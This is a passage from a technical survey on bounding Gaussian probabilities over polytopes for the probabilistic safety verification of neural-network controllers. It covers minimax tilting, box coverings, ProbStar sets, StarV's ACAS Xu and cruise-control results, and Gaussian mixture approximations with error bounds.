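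With $U = 1/4$ the triangle gives $x = 0.216$ and a product of 0.0968, and with $U = 3/4$ it gives $x = 0.694$ and 0.0411. The products at these two evenly spaced points average 0.0689, less than 2% too high. Evenly spread points do better than random ones in higher dimensions too. The common choice is the Richtmyer sequence, which takes multiples of the square roots of primes and keeps the fractional parts. To estimate the error, the software repeats the calculation with, say, twelve random shifts of the sequence and reports the spread of the results.

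Genz-type sequential conditioning is still current practice. The R package *mnorm* (2026) uses special formulas with numerical quadrature in two and three dimensions, and sequential conditioning with a Richtmyer sequence in higher dimensions. *Parallel Approximations for High-Dimensional Multivariate Normal Probability Computation in Confidence Region Detection* (2024) starts from the same transformation.

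The method's weakness is that it draws each variable without accounting for later inequalities. Consider the region $x \ge 0$, $x+y \ge 6$. About four fifths of its mass lies where $x > 2.5$, but the method draws $x$ from the positive half of a standard Gaussian, so only one draw in eighty lands there. A short run may miss that part almost entirely and return an estimate that is too low, with a small spread because the sample weights are all small. Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, warns that the observed variance can be tiny while the true variance is huge. Underestimating the probability of an unsafe region is dangerous because it can make an unsafe system appear safe.

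### Minimax tilting

Botev's remedy is to shift the mean of each draw towards the part of the region that matters. Coordinate $x_k$ now comes from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$, restricted to the same limits, and a weight corrects for the shift. One sample is $e^{\psi(x;\mu)}$ with

$$\psi(x;\mu) = -\mu^\top x + \tfrac12\|\mu\|^2 + \sum_k \log\big[\Phi(\tilde u_k - \mu_k) - \Phi(\tilde l_k - \mu_k)\big].$$

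Setting $\mu = 0$ recovers Genz's method. Botev chooses the $\mu$ that minimizes the largest possible sample. Because $\psi$ is concave in $x$ and convex in $\mu$, a standard solver finds the unique saddle point, usually in negligible time.

The construction also yields a deterministic upper bound. The polytope's mass is the average of $e^\psi$ over the draws, and an average cannot exceed the maximum, so

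$$P(\text{polytope}) \le \max_x e^{\psi(x;\mu)}$$

for every $\mu$. Botev gives a deterministic lower bound too, by fitting the best density with independent coordinates. The table shows both on two families of test cubes with correlated coordinates, at 10,000 points each.

| Region | Dimension | Probability | Genz, reported error | Tilting, reported error | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
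| $[0.5,1]^d$ | 5 | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.08% | 0.002% | 1.01 |
| $[0.5,1]^d$ | 20 | $1.8\times10^{-38}$ | 37% | 0.03% | 1.05 |
| $[0.5,1]^d$ | 50 | $2.1\times10^{-153}$ | no usable result | 0.06% | 1.05 |
| $[0,1]^d$ | 100 | $2.4\times10^{-61}$ | 3% | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| $[0,1]^d$ | 250 | $1.4\times10^{-152}$ | 15% | 0.6% | 10 |

Genz's method loses more accuracy from small probabilities than from high dimension. On 100 random correlation matrices in 100 dimensions, its median error was 1% for the region where every coordinate exceeds −0.5 and 26% for the region where every coordinate exceeds 1. The median errors for tilting were 0.17% and 0.08%. Botev proves that as a region like the second moves further into the tail, the relative error of tilting stays bounded and usually goes to zero. No such result holds as the dimension grows, and Botev considers the method generally reliable only up to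 about 100 dimensions.

A solver that stops slightly short of the maximum returns a value slightly too small, which may not be a valid upper bound for use in a proof. Because $\psi$ is concave, its tangent plane at the solver's point lies above $\psi$ everywhere, so maximising the tangent plane over a bounded polytope with a linear program gives a valid bound. Botev also assumes linearly independent constraints, which limits their number to $d$ in $d$ dimensions, although each may have both a lower and an upper limit. The triangle has three constraints in two dimensions. Dropping or loosening surplus inequalities keeps the upper bound valid but increases it. For example, enlarging the triangle to the unit square raises the mass from 0.068 to 0.117.

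Since each sample lies between 0 and the upper bound, Hoeffding's inequality also gives a confidence interval from independent random draws, and the interval's width doesn't depend on the observed spread. Keeping the error within 1% of the upper bound with confidence $1-10^{-9}$ takes about 107,000 draws.

Some faster approximations come with no estimate or bound on their error. Cunningham and colleagues tested one of these, expectation propagation, which replaces each inequality with a Gaussian factor. They found it very accurate on boxes, but on general polytopes its answers were often good and sometimes could be "almost arbitrarily wrong".

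### Covering the region with boxes

The simplest sound method uses only the product formula. The summed probability of non-overlapping boxes inside the polytope is a lower bound, and the summed probability of boxes that cover it is an upper bound.

With boxes of side 0.5, the box $[0,0.5]^2$ fits inside the triangle and has mass $0.1915^2 = 0.0367$. Two other boxes cross the long side, $[0.5,1]\times[0,0.5]$ and its mirror image, and have mass 0.0287 each. The triangle's mass therefore lies between 0.037 and 0.094.

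To refine the bracket, we keep the first box whole and cut each of the other two into quarters. In each set of four smaller boxes, one is inside the triangle, two cross the long side and one is outside. The bracket becomes 0.053 to 0.081, half as wide as before.

Each further halving of the side roughly halves the gap but doubles the number of undecided boxes. A gap of $10^{-6}$ would require about 115,000 undecided boxes. In $d$ dimensions the boundary has dimension $d-1$, so halving the side multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about $2^{d-1}$, which is 16 in five dimensions and 256 in nine.

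### Bounds from half-spaces

A single linear inequality is always easy. If $z$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $a^\top z$ is a one-dimensional Gaussian and

$$P(a^\top z > b) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{b - a^\top\mu}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}}\right).$$

A polytope lies inside each of its half-spaces, so the smallest half-space probability is an upper bound on the polytope's probability and can be computed without sampling. For the region $x\ge0$, $x+y\ge6$, the bound is $1.1\times10^{-5}$, which is almost exact.

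When the polytope is the safe set, its complement is a union of half-spaces. By the union bound (Boole's inequality), the complement's probability is at most $S_1$, the sum of the half-spaces' probabilities. Bonferroni's inequality gives the lower bound $S_1 - S_2$, where $S_2$ is the sum of the probabilities of all pairwise intersections of the half-spaces.

These bounds are tight when failures are rare. Suppose the controller in the running example halved the state everywhere. Every $x(t)$ would then be a linear function of the noise, and the noise sequences that keep the system safe for ten steps would form a ten-dimensional polytope with twenty faces. Adding the ten two-sided tail probabilities gives a failure probability of at most 0.0046, and subtracting the probability of failing at both steps in each pair gives at least 0.0044. The deviation bound for the same system was 0.043. This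 calculation does not apply to the actual controller, which saturates and so splits the safe set into as many as 19,683 polytopes.

The union bound gives no information about the triangle's probability, because the three half-planes outside it have masses 0.5, 0.5 and 0.24, which add up to more than 1. The second step, subtracting the masses of the pairwise intersections, is exact here because no point violates all three inequalities. It gives a probability of 0.9323 outside the triangle and 0.0677 inside. But the pairwise masses require two-dimensional integrals, and in higher dimensions an exact answer requires the masses of intersections of many half-spaces.

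The same inequalities apply to unions of polytopes. For overlapping sets, *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) uses the full inclusion–exclusion formula, which has $2^n - 1$ terms for $n$ sets, and takes the largest probability of any single set as a lower bound.

### Rounding

Even the product formula can give unsound results in floating-point arithmetic. In double precision, $\Phi(8.5)$ and $\Phi(9)$ both round to 1, so the computed mass of $[8.5, 9]$ is 0 instead of $9.4\times10^{-18}$. Computing the upper tail $1-\Phi$ directly avoids this cancellation, but a proof also requires a guaranteed direction for every remaining error.

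With *directed rounding*, the program rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the bounds hold despite rounding error. To four decimals, $\Phi(0.5)-0.5$ lies between 0.1914 and 0.1915, so the inner box of the triangle has mass between 0.0366 and 0.0367. MPFR, a library for high-precision arithmetic, can round the error function in either direction.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, acknowledge that an implementation has to account for floating-point error in the box probabilities, but they leave it out. If each of 100,000 boxes is off by $10^{-16}$, the total is off by $10^{-11}$, which matters only for failure probabilities near that level.

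### Subdividing the input of a network

Box coverings can avoid the polytopes. One can cut the input space into boxes and use bound propagation to classify each box as safe, unsafe or undecided, instead of finding the set of unsafe inputs and integrating over it. If $L_s$ is the total probability of the safe boxes and $U_s$ is 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe ones, the probability of a safe output lies in $[L_s, U_s]$.

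Boetius and colleagues repeatedly split the undecided boxes with the most probability mass. They allow unbounded boxes, so they don't need to truncate Gaussian tails, and they handle correlated inputs by adding the map $\mu + L\xi$ as an extra first layer of the network. They prove that the bounds are valid at every iteration and that they converge with suitable splitting rules. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu networks, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound tool.

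Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, try to choose better cuts. Their *probabilistic hulls* are boxes aligned with the axes of the Gaussian. The program takes the undecided box with the most mass and samples points in it, favouring those whose outputs fall near the safety boundary. It fits a regression tree to these points, cuts the box along the tree's splits, and checks every piece with CROWN. An unlucky sample can lead to poor cuts but not to a false bound, because a box counts as safe only if CROWN verifies it. The search starts from a bounded region holding, for example, 99.999% of the mass, and everything outside it stays undecided.

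On nine ACAS Xu networks with five inputs, $U_s - L_s$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, and the runs took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes on a GPU. The gap was smaller than a ProbStar tool's on all nine networks. The improvement comes entirely from $L_s$, the bound that matters for safety because $1 - L_s$ bounds the failure probability. For network 1-6, the bound on failure probability fell from 0.066 to 0.015, but Li and colleagues tuned their settings on this network, and it has the smallest gap of the nine. Plain branch and bound timed out after two hours every time, but it always split the longest side, a rule that Boetius and colleagues had already found inferior in practice.

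The gaps are wide partly because the experiments stop when no single undecided box has probability above a threshold such as $10^{-5}$, however many boxes remain. The stated algorithm and its convergence theorem instead use the total probability of the undecided boxes. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, and a gap of 0.65 leaves the probability largely undetermined. Control loops are harder still because noise enters at every step, so even a one-dimensional loop has ten random inputs over ten steps.

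### When the geometry is exact and the integral is not

In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues describe a tool that offers "exact" quantitative verification with ProbStars. The polytopes are exact because the tool follows every linear piece of a ReLU network and finds every polytope of inputs that leads to an unsafe output. But for ACAS Xu these polytopes are five-dimensional, and their Gaussian probabilities have no general closed form. If a numerical integrator computes these probabilities, the final probability is an estimate.

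For network 1-6, StarV found 80,621 unsafe output sets with a total probability of $9.07\times10^{-6}$, and reported this as both the lower and the upper bound. A simulation with ten million samples in the same table gave $4\times10^{-7}$, which is four unsafe samples, but at StarV's probability there should be about ninety. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The integration may be inaccurate, or the two calculations may have used different input distributions. We can't tell which from the table.

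Tran's results for an adaptive cruise controller have a similar problem. They give an interval for the probability that, at some time within $T$ steps, the car gets too close to the one ahead and stays too close for five steps. The interval is 0.0190 to 0.0191 for $T=20$, but 0.0121 to 0.0125 for $T=30$. A longer window cannot make the event less likely, so if both runs start from the same distribution, at least one interval is wrong.

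Accounting correctly for the integration error would require only modest extra computation per polytope. With Hoeffding's inequality and a total risk of $10^{-9}$ shared among 80,621 polytopes, each polytope needs about 164,000 draws instead of 107,000 to keep the error within 1% of its upper bound. The result then holds with a stated confidence. To give a sound bound, however, the tool has to replace each estimate with a deterministic upper bound and sum these bounds.

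## Probabilistic star sets

A probabilistic star set, or *ProbStar*, represents a random state as an affine function of Gaussian variables and uses linear inequalities to define which values of those variables it covers. For ReLU networks that control linear plants, ProbStars represent the reachable states without geometric approximation. However, one set splits into many during the analysis, and process noise increases their number much faster than a random initial state does.

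Ordinary star sets came first, as a tool for simulation-based verification of large linear systems, according to *NNV* (2020), which describes an earlier verification tool for networks. As *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) defines it, a star consists of a centre $c$, a basis matrix $V$ and a predicate, which is a condition on the coefficients $\alpha$ that multiply the basis vectors. A ProbStar uses linear inequalities as the predicate and makes the coefficients Gaussian:

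$$X = \{\,c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\}, \qquad \alpha \sim N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The probability of a probabilistic star set is $P(C\alpha \le d)$, the probability that the Gaussian vector $\alpha$ lies in the polytope defined by these inequalities. It does not depend on the centre and basis, which determine where the states lie.

### Moving a ProbStar through the loop

An affine map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ changes the centre to $Wc+b$ and the basis to $WV$. It does not change the inequalities, so the probability stays the same.

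To intersect a ProbStar with a half-space $a^\top x \le g$, substitute $x = c+V\alpha$. This gives one more inequality on $\alpha$,

$$a^\top V\alpha \;\le\; g - a^\top c,$$

and the centre and basis do not change.

A ReLU needs both operations. If neuron $i$ can be positive or negative, the algorithm makes two copies of the set and adds the constraint $x_i \ge 0$ to one and $x_i \le 0$ to the other. In the second copy, it then sets row $i$ of the centre and basis to zero, because the neuron outputs zero there. If the neuron has the same sign throughout the set, no split is necessary. Checking this can require solving a linear program for each neuron, and *NNV* avoids many of these programs by first estimating each neuron's range from the ranges of the $\alpha$ variables.

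The two copies may overlap in state space, but they share values of $\alpha$ only on a boundary of probability zero. The probability of a union of pieces is therefore the sum of their probabilities.

For a linear plant $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)$, the state in any one piece is $c+V\alpha$ and the network's output is $e + E\alpha$, with the same $\alpha$ in both. The next state is

$$(Ac+Be) + (AV+BE)\,\alpha + G\beta,$$

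where $\beta$ is a fresh standard Gaussian and $GG^\top$ is the covariance of the noise. This is again a ProbStar. The shared variables preserve the link between state and input, which *NNV* gives as a main advantage of stars in closed loop, and which interval methods lose when they bound the control separately. Since every operation is exact, the result after any number of steps is a union of ProbStars that describes the random state exactly.

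The argument fails for a nonlinear plant or a tanh network because the next state is no longer a piecewise affine function of $\alpha$ with finitely many pieces. Tran and colleagues' tool StarV computes probabilities only for linear plants and networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU and leaky ReLU.

### Two steps of the example

The running example starts at $x(0)=0$, where the control is zero, so $x(1) = 0.5\alpha_1$ with $\alpha_1$ a standard Gaussian. This is one ProbStar with no inequalities.

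The next evaluation of the controller splits the star set into three pieces. The first neuron's input is $0.5\alpha_1 + 1$, which is positive when $\alpha_1 > -2$. The second neuron's input is $0.5\alpha_1 - 1$, which is positive when $\alpha_1 > 2$. The second neuron therefore cannot be on while the first is off, which rules out one of the four on–off combinations.

| Range of $\alpha_1$ | Probability | Control | $x(2)$ |
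|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1 \le -2$ | 0.0228 | $0.5$ | $0.5 + 0.5\alpha_1 + 0.5\alpha_2$ |
| $-2 \le \alpha_1 \le 2$ | 0.9545 | $-0.25\alpha_1$ | $0.25\alpha_1 + 0.5\alpha_2$ |
| $\alpha_1 \ge 2$ | 0.0228 | $-0.5$ | $-0.5 + 0.5\alpha_1 + 0.5\alpha_2$ |

The probability of $x(2) \ge 2$ is the total mass of the pieces after that inequality is added to each one. In the last row the inequality becomes $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 5$, and the resulting polytope has mass 0.000168. The middle row contributes 0.000109 and the first row almost nothing. Doubling the total to include $x(2)\le -2$ gives 0.00055, the same marginal probability that numerical integration gave in the first section. The two pieces where the controller saturates have less than 5% of the probability but account for about 61% of the unsafe outcomes.

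ProbStars can also give the failure probability, because $\alpha_1$ appears in both $x(1)$ and $x(2)$. Adding the constraint $|\alpha_1| < 4$ to every piece removes the paths that were already unsafe at time 1. The failure probability is the remaining unsafe probability at time 2 plus the 0.000063 from time 1, which totals 0.000602.

### How fast the pieces multiply

Every step adds one noise variable and can split each existing piece into three. If the initial state is also Gaussian, ten steps allow up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ pieces in eleven variables. A known initial state removes one split and one variable, which leaves the $3^9 = 19{,}683$ pieces counted in the first section. None of these is empty, because a Gaussian disturbance can move the state from any region of the controller to any other.

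If only the initial state is random, $x(10)$ is a piecewise-linear function of that one variable. Each evaluation adds at most two breakpoints, which are the initial states from which the state arrives at 1 or −1. Ten steps therefore give at most 21 pieces, and each is an interval whose probability has a simple formula.

The difference is even greater with a larger controller. An ACAS Xu network can split one input box into 376,352 pieces. If fresh noise spread the state over a similar box before a second evaluation, there could be $1.4\times10^{11}$ pieces. Some growth of this kind is hard to avoid because, as Boetius and colleagues point out, probabilistic verification is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They add that this does not determine which problems can be solved in practice.

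### Do the tools include process noise?

From their descriptions, the published probabilistic star methods do not appear to add new random variables at each step. Tran and colleagues describe StarV as handling a truncated Gaussian distribution over inputs, and its users supply an input set and a number of time steps. Qing Liu's master's thesis (2024), which applies ProbStars to linear systems without a network, also computes reachable sets from a given set of initial states. In the slides on temporal logic, Tran writes the probability for a cruise controller as conditional on the initial set $X_0$.

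Tran and colleagues motivate the probabilistic approach with uncertainty in sensing and actuation, which affects a real vehicle at every step. However, their closed-loop guarantee covers only a system that starts from an uncertain state and then runs without disturbance. Running times from such experiments are therefore weak evidence of how long the analysis would take for a loop with process noise.

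Adding $G\beta$ only appends columns to the basis, so the representation is not an obstacle. The difficulty is integrating over so many high-dimensional polytopes. Twelve noise coordinates over ten steps give 120 variables, and Botev considers minimax tilting reliable only up to about 100.

### ACAS Xu and the truncated tail

The main evidence for ProbStars comes from tests on the ACAS Xu networks, each of which has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. These tests cover the networks alone, with no plant or time steps. According to *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, each input is Gaussian, with its mean at the centre of an allowed interval and the ends of the interval three standard deviations away. The box of allowed inputs then has probability $0.9973^5 = 0.98657$.

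ProbStars do not require this truncation, and the running example above does not use it. But over an unbounded input space, every neuron whose input varies with $\alpha$ causes a split, because its input is positive in some places and negative in others. Truncation removes many of these splits.

Property 2 requires that the score for "clear of conflict" never be the highest of the network's five outputs. On network 1-6, the violation probability of $9.07\times10^{-6}$ from the previous section covers only the box. Over the whole input space, StarV gives that number as its lower bound and 0.0134 as its upper bound. The upper bound is almost 1,500 times the lower bound, which took 21 minutes to compute. The difference between them, 0.013426, is exactly the probability mass outside the box.

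Cutting the Gaussians at five standard deviations would reduce the tail probability to about $3\times10^{-6}$. However, the property fixes the allowed input intervals, so a wider box would include inputs with no specified correct output. For this benchmark, the probability computed inside the box is therefore more meaningful. In a control loop, the tail can't be ignored, because the system can still be in a state outside the box.

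### Filtering

StarV can save time by discarding every intermediate set whose probability is below a threshold. It does not propagate these sets to the output, so it cannot determine whether they are safe. Its lower bound on the violation probability therefore includes only the probability of the remaining unsafe sets. Its upper bound adds the total probability of the discarded sets, treating them all as unsafe.

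In the running example, a threshold of 0.03 would discard both saturated pieces after one evaluation. The marginal probability of being unsafe at time 2 would then be bounded between 0.0002 and 0.046, while its true value is 0.00055. The interval is still valid, but its upper bound mainly reflects how much probability the filter discarded. Filtering by probability removes rare states first, and under a competent controller most failures come from rare states.

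The same happens on ACAS Xu. The table gives Tran and colleagues' results for violations inside the box, with and without filtering. An input violates Property 3 when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, and on network 1-7 every input in the box violates it.

| Property, network | Threshold | Output sets | Violation probability | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1-6 | none | 376,352 | 0.0000091 | 1,287 |
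| 2, 1-6 | $10^{-5}$ | 4,874 | 0.0000039 to 0.054 | 228 |
| 3, 1-7 | none | 500 | 0.98657 | 7.5 |
| 3, 1-7 | $10^{-5}$ | 190 | 0.98497 to 0.98531 | 6.6 |

For property 2, filtering reduces the number of output sets by a factor of 77 and the time by a factor of 5.6, but it raises the upper bound by a factor of about 6,000. Each discarded set has a tiny probability, but there are more than 5,000 of them. Time falls less than the number of sets partly because the tool has to estimate the probability of intermediate sets to decide which to drop. Adding the tail mass raises the upper bound from 0.054 to 0.067.

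The property 3 rows contain an error. Since every input in the box is unsafe, the kept and discarded mass should add up to the mass of the box, 0.98657, but they add up to 0.98531, so the filtered interval excludes the true value. Numerical integration is the likely cause. Filtering cannot be the cause, because the upper bound includes the discarded mass. The error of 0.0013 is over a hundred times the violation probability on network 1-6.

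Property 3 also helps explain the discrepancy noted in the previous section, where simulation on network 1-6 gave $4\times10^{-7}$. For property 3, simulation gives 1 and StarV gives 0.98657, so the simulation apparently samples from the Gaussian rescaled to the box. The rescaling explains a difference of 1.4%, but not the factor of twenty on network 1-6. Goubault and colleagues list a third value for the network 1-6 query, $1.87\times10^{-5}$, from the original ProbStar experiments of 2023. The two supposedly exact results differ by a factor of two, which suggests that integration error is at least part of the problem.

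### Comparisons with guaranteed methods

In the comparison that Li and colleagues ran on property 2, their own method and the filtered ProbStars both seem to pay for the same tail. None of the safety probabilities that Li and colleagues prove for ACAS Xu exceeds 0.9865, just under the mass of the three-standard-deviation box. If so, their interval of width 0.0153 on network 1-6 contains 0.0134 of tail and only 0.0019 of undecided mass inside the box. The filtered ProbStar leaves about 0.053 undecided there. The improvement inside the box is then nearly thirtyfold, much more than the published totals suggest. (Their ProbStar entry for this network also implies a violation probability of at least 0.0028. The 2023 value was $2.8\times10^{-6}$, and the other eight networks agree, so this is probably a slip by a factor of a thousand.)

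The results depend on the threshold as much as on the method. For the rocket-landing controller, Li and colleagues used a threshold of $10^{-3}$, and ProbStars left 0.72 of the probability undecided on the first network and property. The 2023 experiments used $10^{-5}$ and obtained an upper bound of 0.067 on the violation probability. This computation took 19 minutes, compared with just over two minutes at $10^{-3}$, but the two were run on different computers.

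Goubault and colleagues avoid numerical integration. They replace each input distribution with a finite collection of intervals, each with a known weight, and combine these into boxes. They propagate each box through the network as a zonotope, with a guaranteed enclosure at every ReLU, so the final bounds are also guaranteed. On the nine property 2 networks, their upper bound was lower than the filtered ProbStar's in five cases and higher in four. Their runs took 40 to 52 seconds, compared with 140 to 505 seconds for ProbStars. However, the version that produced these results needs independent inputs, and the states of a control loop become correlated after one step.

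### ProbStar temporal logic

Many requirements involve the order and duration of events as well as safety at each step. To express them, *ProbStar temporal logic* combines conditions of the form "the state is in this half-space" using the operators *not*, *and*, *next*, *always* and *eventually*. *Always* and *eventually* apply over a bounded interval of time steps.

A formula applies to a trace, which is a sequence of ProbStars $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_T$ that follows one history of the controller's splits. All ProbStars in a trace share the same variables $\alpha$, so a condition on the state at any time is an inequality on $\alpha$. *Always* requires all of the inequalities in a list to hold, while *eventually* requires at least one of several conditions to hold, which gives a union of sets of $\alpha$ values.

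The algorithm first rewrites the formula as an *or* of *and*s, then substitutes the sets of the trace. Each *and* becomes one ProbStar $S_i$, and the satisfying set is $S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n$. Its probability follows from inclusion–exclusion:

$$P\Big(\bigcup_i S_i\Big) = \sum_i P(S_i) - \sum_{i<j} P(S_i\cap S_j) + \dots$$

Intersections of ProbStars from one trace are also ProbStars, so every term is the probability that a Gaussian vector lies in a polytope. When there are too many terms, StarV can use an approximate algorithm that computes only lower and upper bounds. The largest $P(S_i)$ gives a lower bound and the union bound gives an upper bound, and both are quick to compute.

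In the running example, the property "eventually unsafe within two steps" gives eight non-empty sets, two at time 1 and two for each of the three pieces at time 2. The full formula has 255 terms, though most of the intersections are empty. The probability of the largest single set gives a lower bound of 0.00017, and the sum over all eight sets gives an upper bound of 0.00062. A safety proof relies on the upper bound, which here is close to the true probability of 0.00060.

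Computing the probability of staying safe at both times is simpler. Within each piece, a single list of inequalities defines this condition, so there are only three sets, and they do not overlap. Their probabilities can be added without inclusion–exclusion, giving 0.999398. But the failure probability is then 1 − 0.999398 = 0.000602, and an integration error of 0.1% in the total would be larger than that.

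### Adaptive cruise control

The closed-loop evidence comes from an example in which one car follows another at a safe distance. The plant is linear, and the network has five layers of twenty neurons. Tran and colleagues compare StarV with a neurosymbolic verifier, which turns the temporal property into a larger network and computes *robustness*, a margin that is positive when the property holds.

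| Horizon | Satisfaction probability | StarV (seconds) | Neurosymbolic verifier (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 | 76.0 |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 | 137.2 |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 | 356.7 |

The neurosymbolic verifier found margins between 24 and 49 over the whole initial set, so every run that starts there satisfies the property, and the probability of 0.9512 does not mean that the car breaks the rule in one run out of twenty. The probability is probably below 1 because it leaves out the tails of the initial distribution. Four independent Gaussians, each cut at 2.5 standard deviations, have a joint mass of $0.98758^4 = 0.9512$. Leaving out the tails would also explain why the probability stays the same as the horizon grows, since with process noise it would have to fall.

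In the experiment, StarV was between seven and fifteen times faster, and its running time grew by a factor of 16 while the horizon grew by a factor of five. That growth is modest for an exact method and is consistent with a system in which only the initial state is random.

In Tran's slides, the probability of getting too close and staying too close for five steps falls from about 0.019 to 0.012 when the window grows from 20 to 30 steps, which is the anomaly noted in the previous section. Relying on the largest set could make the lower bound drop, because more splitting produces smaller sets, but it could not push a valid upper bound below 0.019.

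One possible cause is how the program handles the end of the trace. If it stops at step 20 and checks the five-step condition only on the steps it has, it would count a car that is too close at step 20 even if the car recovers at step 21. The longer run would correctly leave that car out. The slides neither confirm this nor give another explanation, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of how risk changes with the horizon.

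## Gaussian mixtures with proven error bounds

A union of probabilistic star sets represents the distribution of the state exactly, but process noise can triple the number of pieces at every step of the running example. Mixture methods avoid this growth by approximating the distribution at each step with a weighted sum of Gaussians, called a *Gaussian mixture*. The user controls the number of Gaussians. The methods add up the errors from each approximation, and the total is a proven bound on the error.

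### Building the mixture

In their 2024 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues divide the state space into cells and choose a point $c_k$ in each, normally the centre. They then treat all the probability in a cell as if it sat at that point. The closed-loop map sends the point to $f(c_k)$, and the noise spreads it into a Gaussian. If $\hat P_{t-1}$ is the approximation at time $t-1$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, the next approximation is

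$$\hat P_t = \sum_k \omega_k\, N\big(f(c_k), \Sigma\big), \qquad \omega_k = \hat P_{t-1}(\text{cell } k).$$

In the running example, $x(1)$ is exactly Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With cells of width 0.1, the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 has probability 0.0436, and its centre, 0.55, moves to 0.275. The cell therefore contributes a Gaussian with mean 0.275 and weight 0.0436 to the mixture for $x(2)$. About 60 such cells cover the range from −3 to 3.

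The method uses full Gaussians without truncating the noise. It treats everything outside the grid as one additional cell, which adds at most its own probability to the error. When the cells are boxes and the noise coordinates are independent, the weights are sums of the box probabilities from the section on polytopes. Computing each weight requires the probability of that cell under every Gaussian in the previous mixture, so the work per step grows with the square of the number of cells.

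### How the error accumulates

The error measure is the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$. If this distance is at most 0.02, the mixture's probability for any event, such as the state being in the unsafe set, is off by at most 0.02.

The proof compares both distributions with a third, $\tilde P_t$, which results from sending the old mixture $\hat P_{t-1}$ through the true dynamics without moving anything to cell centres. By the triangle inequality,

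$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t, \hat P_t) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_t, \tilde P_t) + \mathrm{TV}(\tilde P_t, \hat P_t).$$

In the first term, two distributions go through the same random step, which cannot increase the total variation distance between them. This term is therefore at most the old error $\mathrm{TV}(P_{t-1}, \hat P_{t-1})$. The other term is the new error from moving each state $x$ to the centre of its cell, which replaces a Gaussian centred on $f(x)$ with one centred on $f(c_k)$. Taking the worst $x$ in every cell gives

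$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t, \hat P_t) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{t-1}, \hat P_{t-1}) + \sum_k \omega_k \max_{x \in \text{cell } k} \mathrm{TV}\big(N(f(x),\Sigma),\, N(f(c_k),\Sigma)\big).$$

The distance between two Gaussians with the same covariance has a closed form, so the maximum equals

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\max_{x \in \text{cell } k} \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{(f(x)-f(c_k))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-f(c_k))}\Big).$$

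In the example, $f$ halves distances near the target, so a state at the edge of a cell ends up 0.025 from where the centre does. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives an error of 0.020 for that cell. In the saturated region the distance is 0.05 and the error is 0.040, but less than a tenth of the probability lies there, so each step after the first adds about 0.02. The first step adds nothing because the initial state is known. By time 10 the total is about 0.19.

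The true probability of being unsafe at time 10 is about 0.002, so almost all of the bound of roughly 0.19 comes from its approximation-error term. The mixture's actual error is much smaller, about 0.001 or less per step. States to the left of a cell's centre shift the next Gaussian one way and states to the right shift it the other way, so most of the error cancels. The proof takes absolute values before this cancellation can occur, and it also uses the worst state's error for every state in a cell.

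### Small noise and finer cells

The error formula divides the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(c_k)$ by the size of the noise, so less noise gives a worse bound. Without noise, two distinct points have total variation distance 1, however close they are. If the state's spread comes only from the noise, the spread shrinks with the noise and the same number of cells suffices. Low noise is a problem when the state is spread widely compared with the noise of a single step, for example because the initial state is uncertain.

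Figueiredo and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional polynomial system with a fixed initial distribution. The table gives the total variation bound after one step.

| Noise variance | Initial grid (about 120 Gaussians) | Two refinements (about 2,000) | Five refinements (31,000 to 127,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.205 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
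| 0.001 | 0.471 | 0.151 | 0.020 |

Figueiredo and colleagues' program starts with a box that holds nearly all the probability and halves it repeatedly until each cell holds about 1%. It then computes each cell's contribution to the error bound and, where the contribution exceeds a threshold, cuts the cell in half along every axis. In $d$ dimensions, this produces $2^d$ smaller cells and roughly halves the contribution. Halving the bound in the two-dimensional test therefore takes about four times as many Gaussians. They prove that this refinement can make the bound as small as desired for any noise whose density varies continuously with the state.

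They also compared refinement with an evenly spaced grid of the same size. Two of the four systems are linear, one with a two-peaked initial distribution and one with uniform noise. The others are the polynomial system and a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and is described by its position and heading.

| System | Last step | Bound with refinement | Bound with even grid |
|---|---|---|---|
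| Bimodal, linear | 10 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Polynomial | 7 | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| Uniform noise, linear | 5 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Dubins car | 5 | 0.198 | 1.00 |

Refinement matters most for the car, where the even grid gives an error of 0.99 after one step. Even with refinement, the error after five steps is 0.198, which is too large to certify that failure is rare.

### One time step or the whole path

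For the bimodal system, Figueiredo and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the probability that the system is in an obstacle at each step by adding the error bound to the mixture's probability. They compared these upper bounds with 10,000 simulated runs.

| Time step | Upper bound | Simulated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 21.5% | 18.4% |
| 6 | 42.1% | 38.0% |
| 7 | 25.6% | 20.9% |
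| 8 | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.0% |

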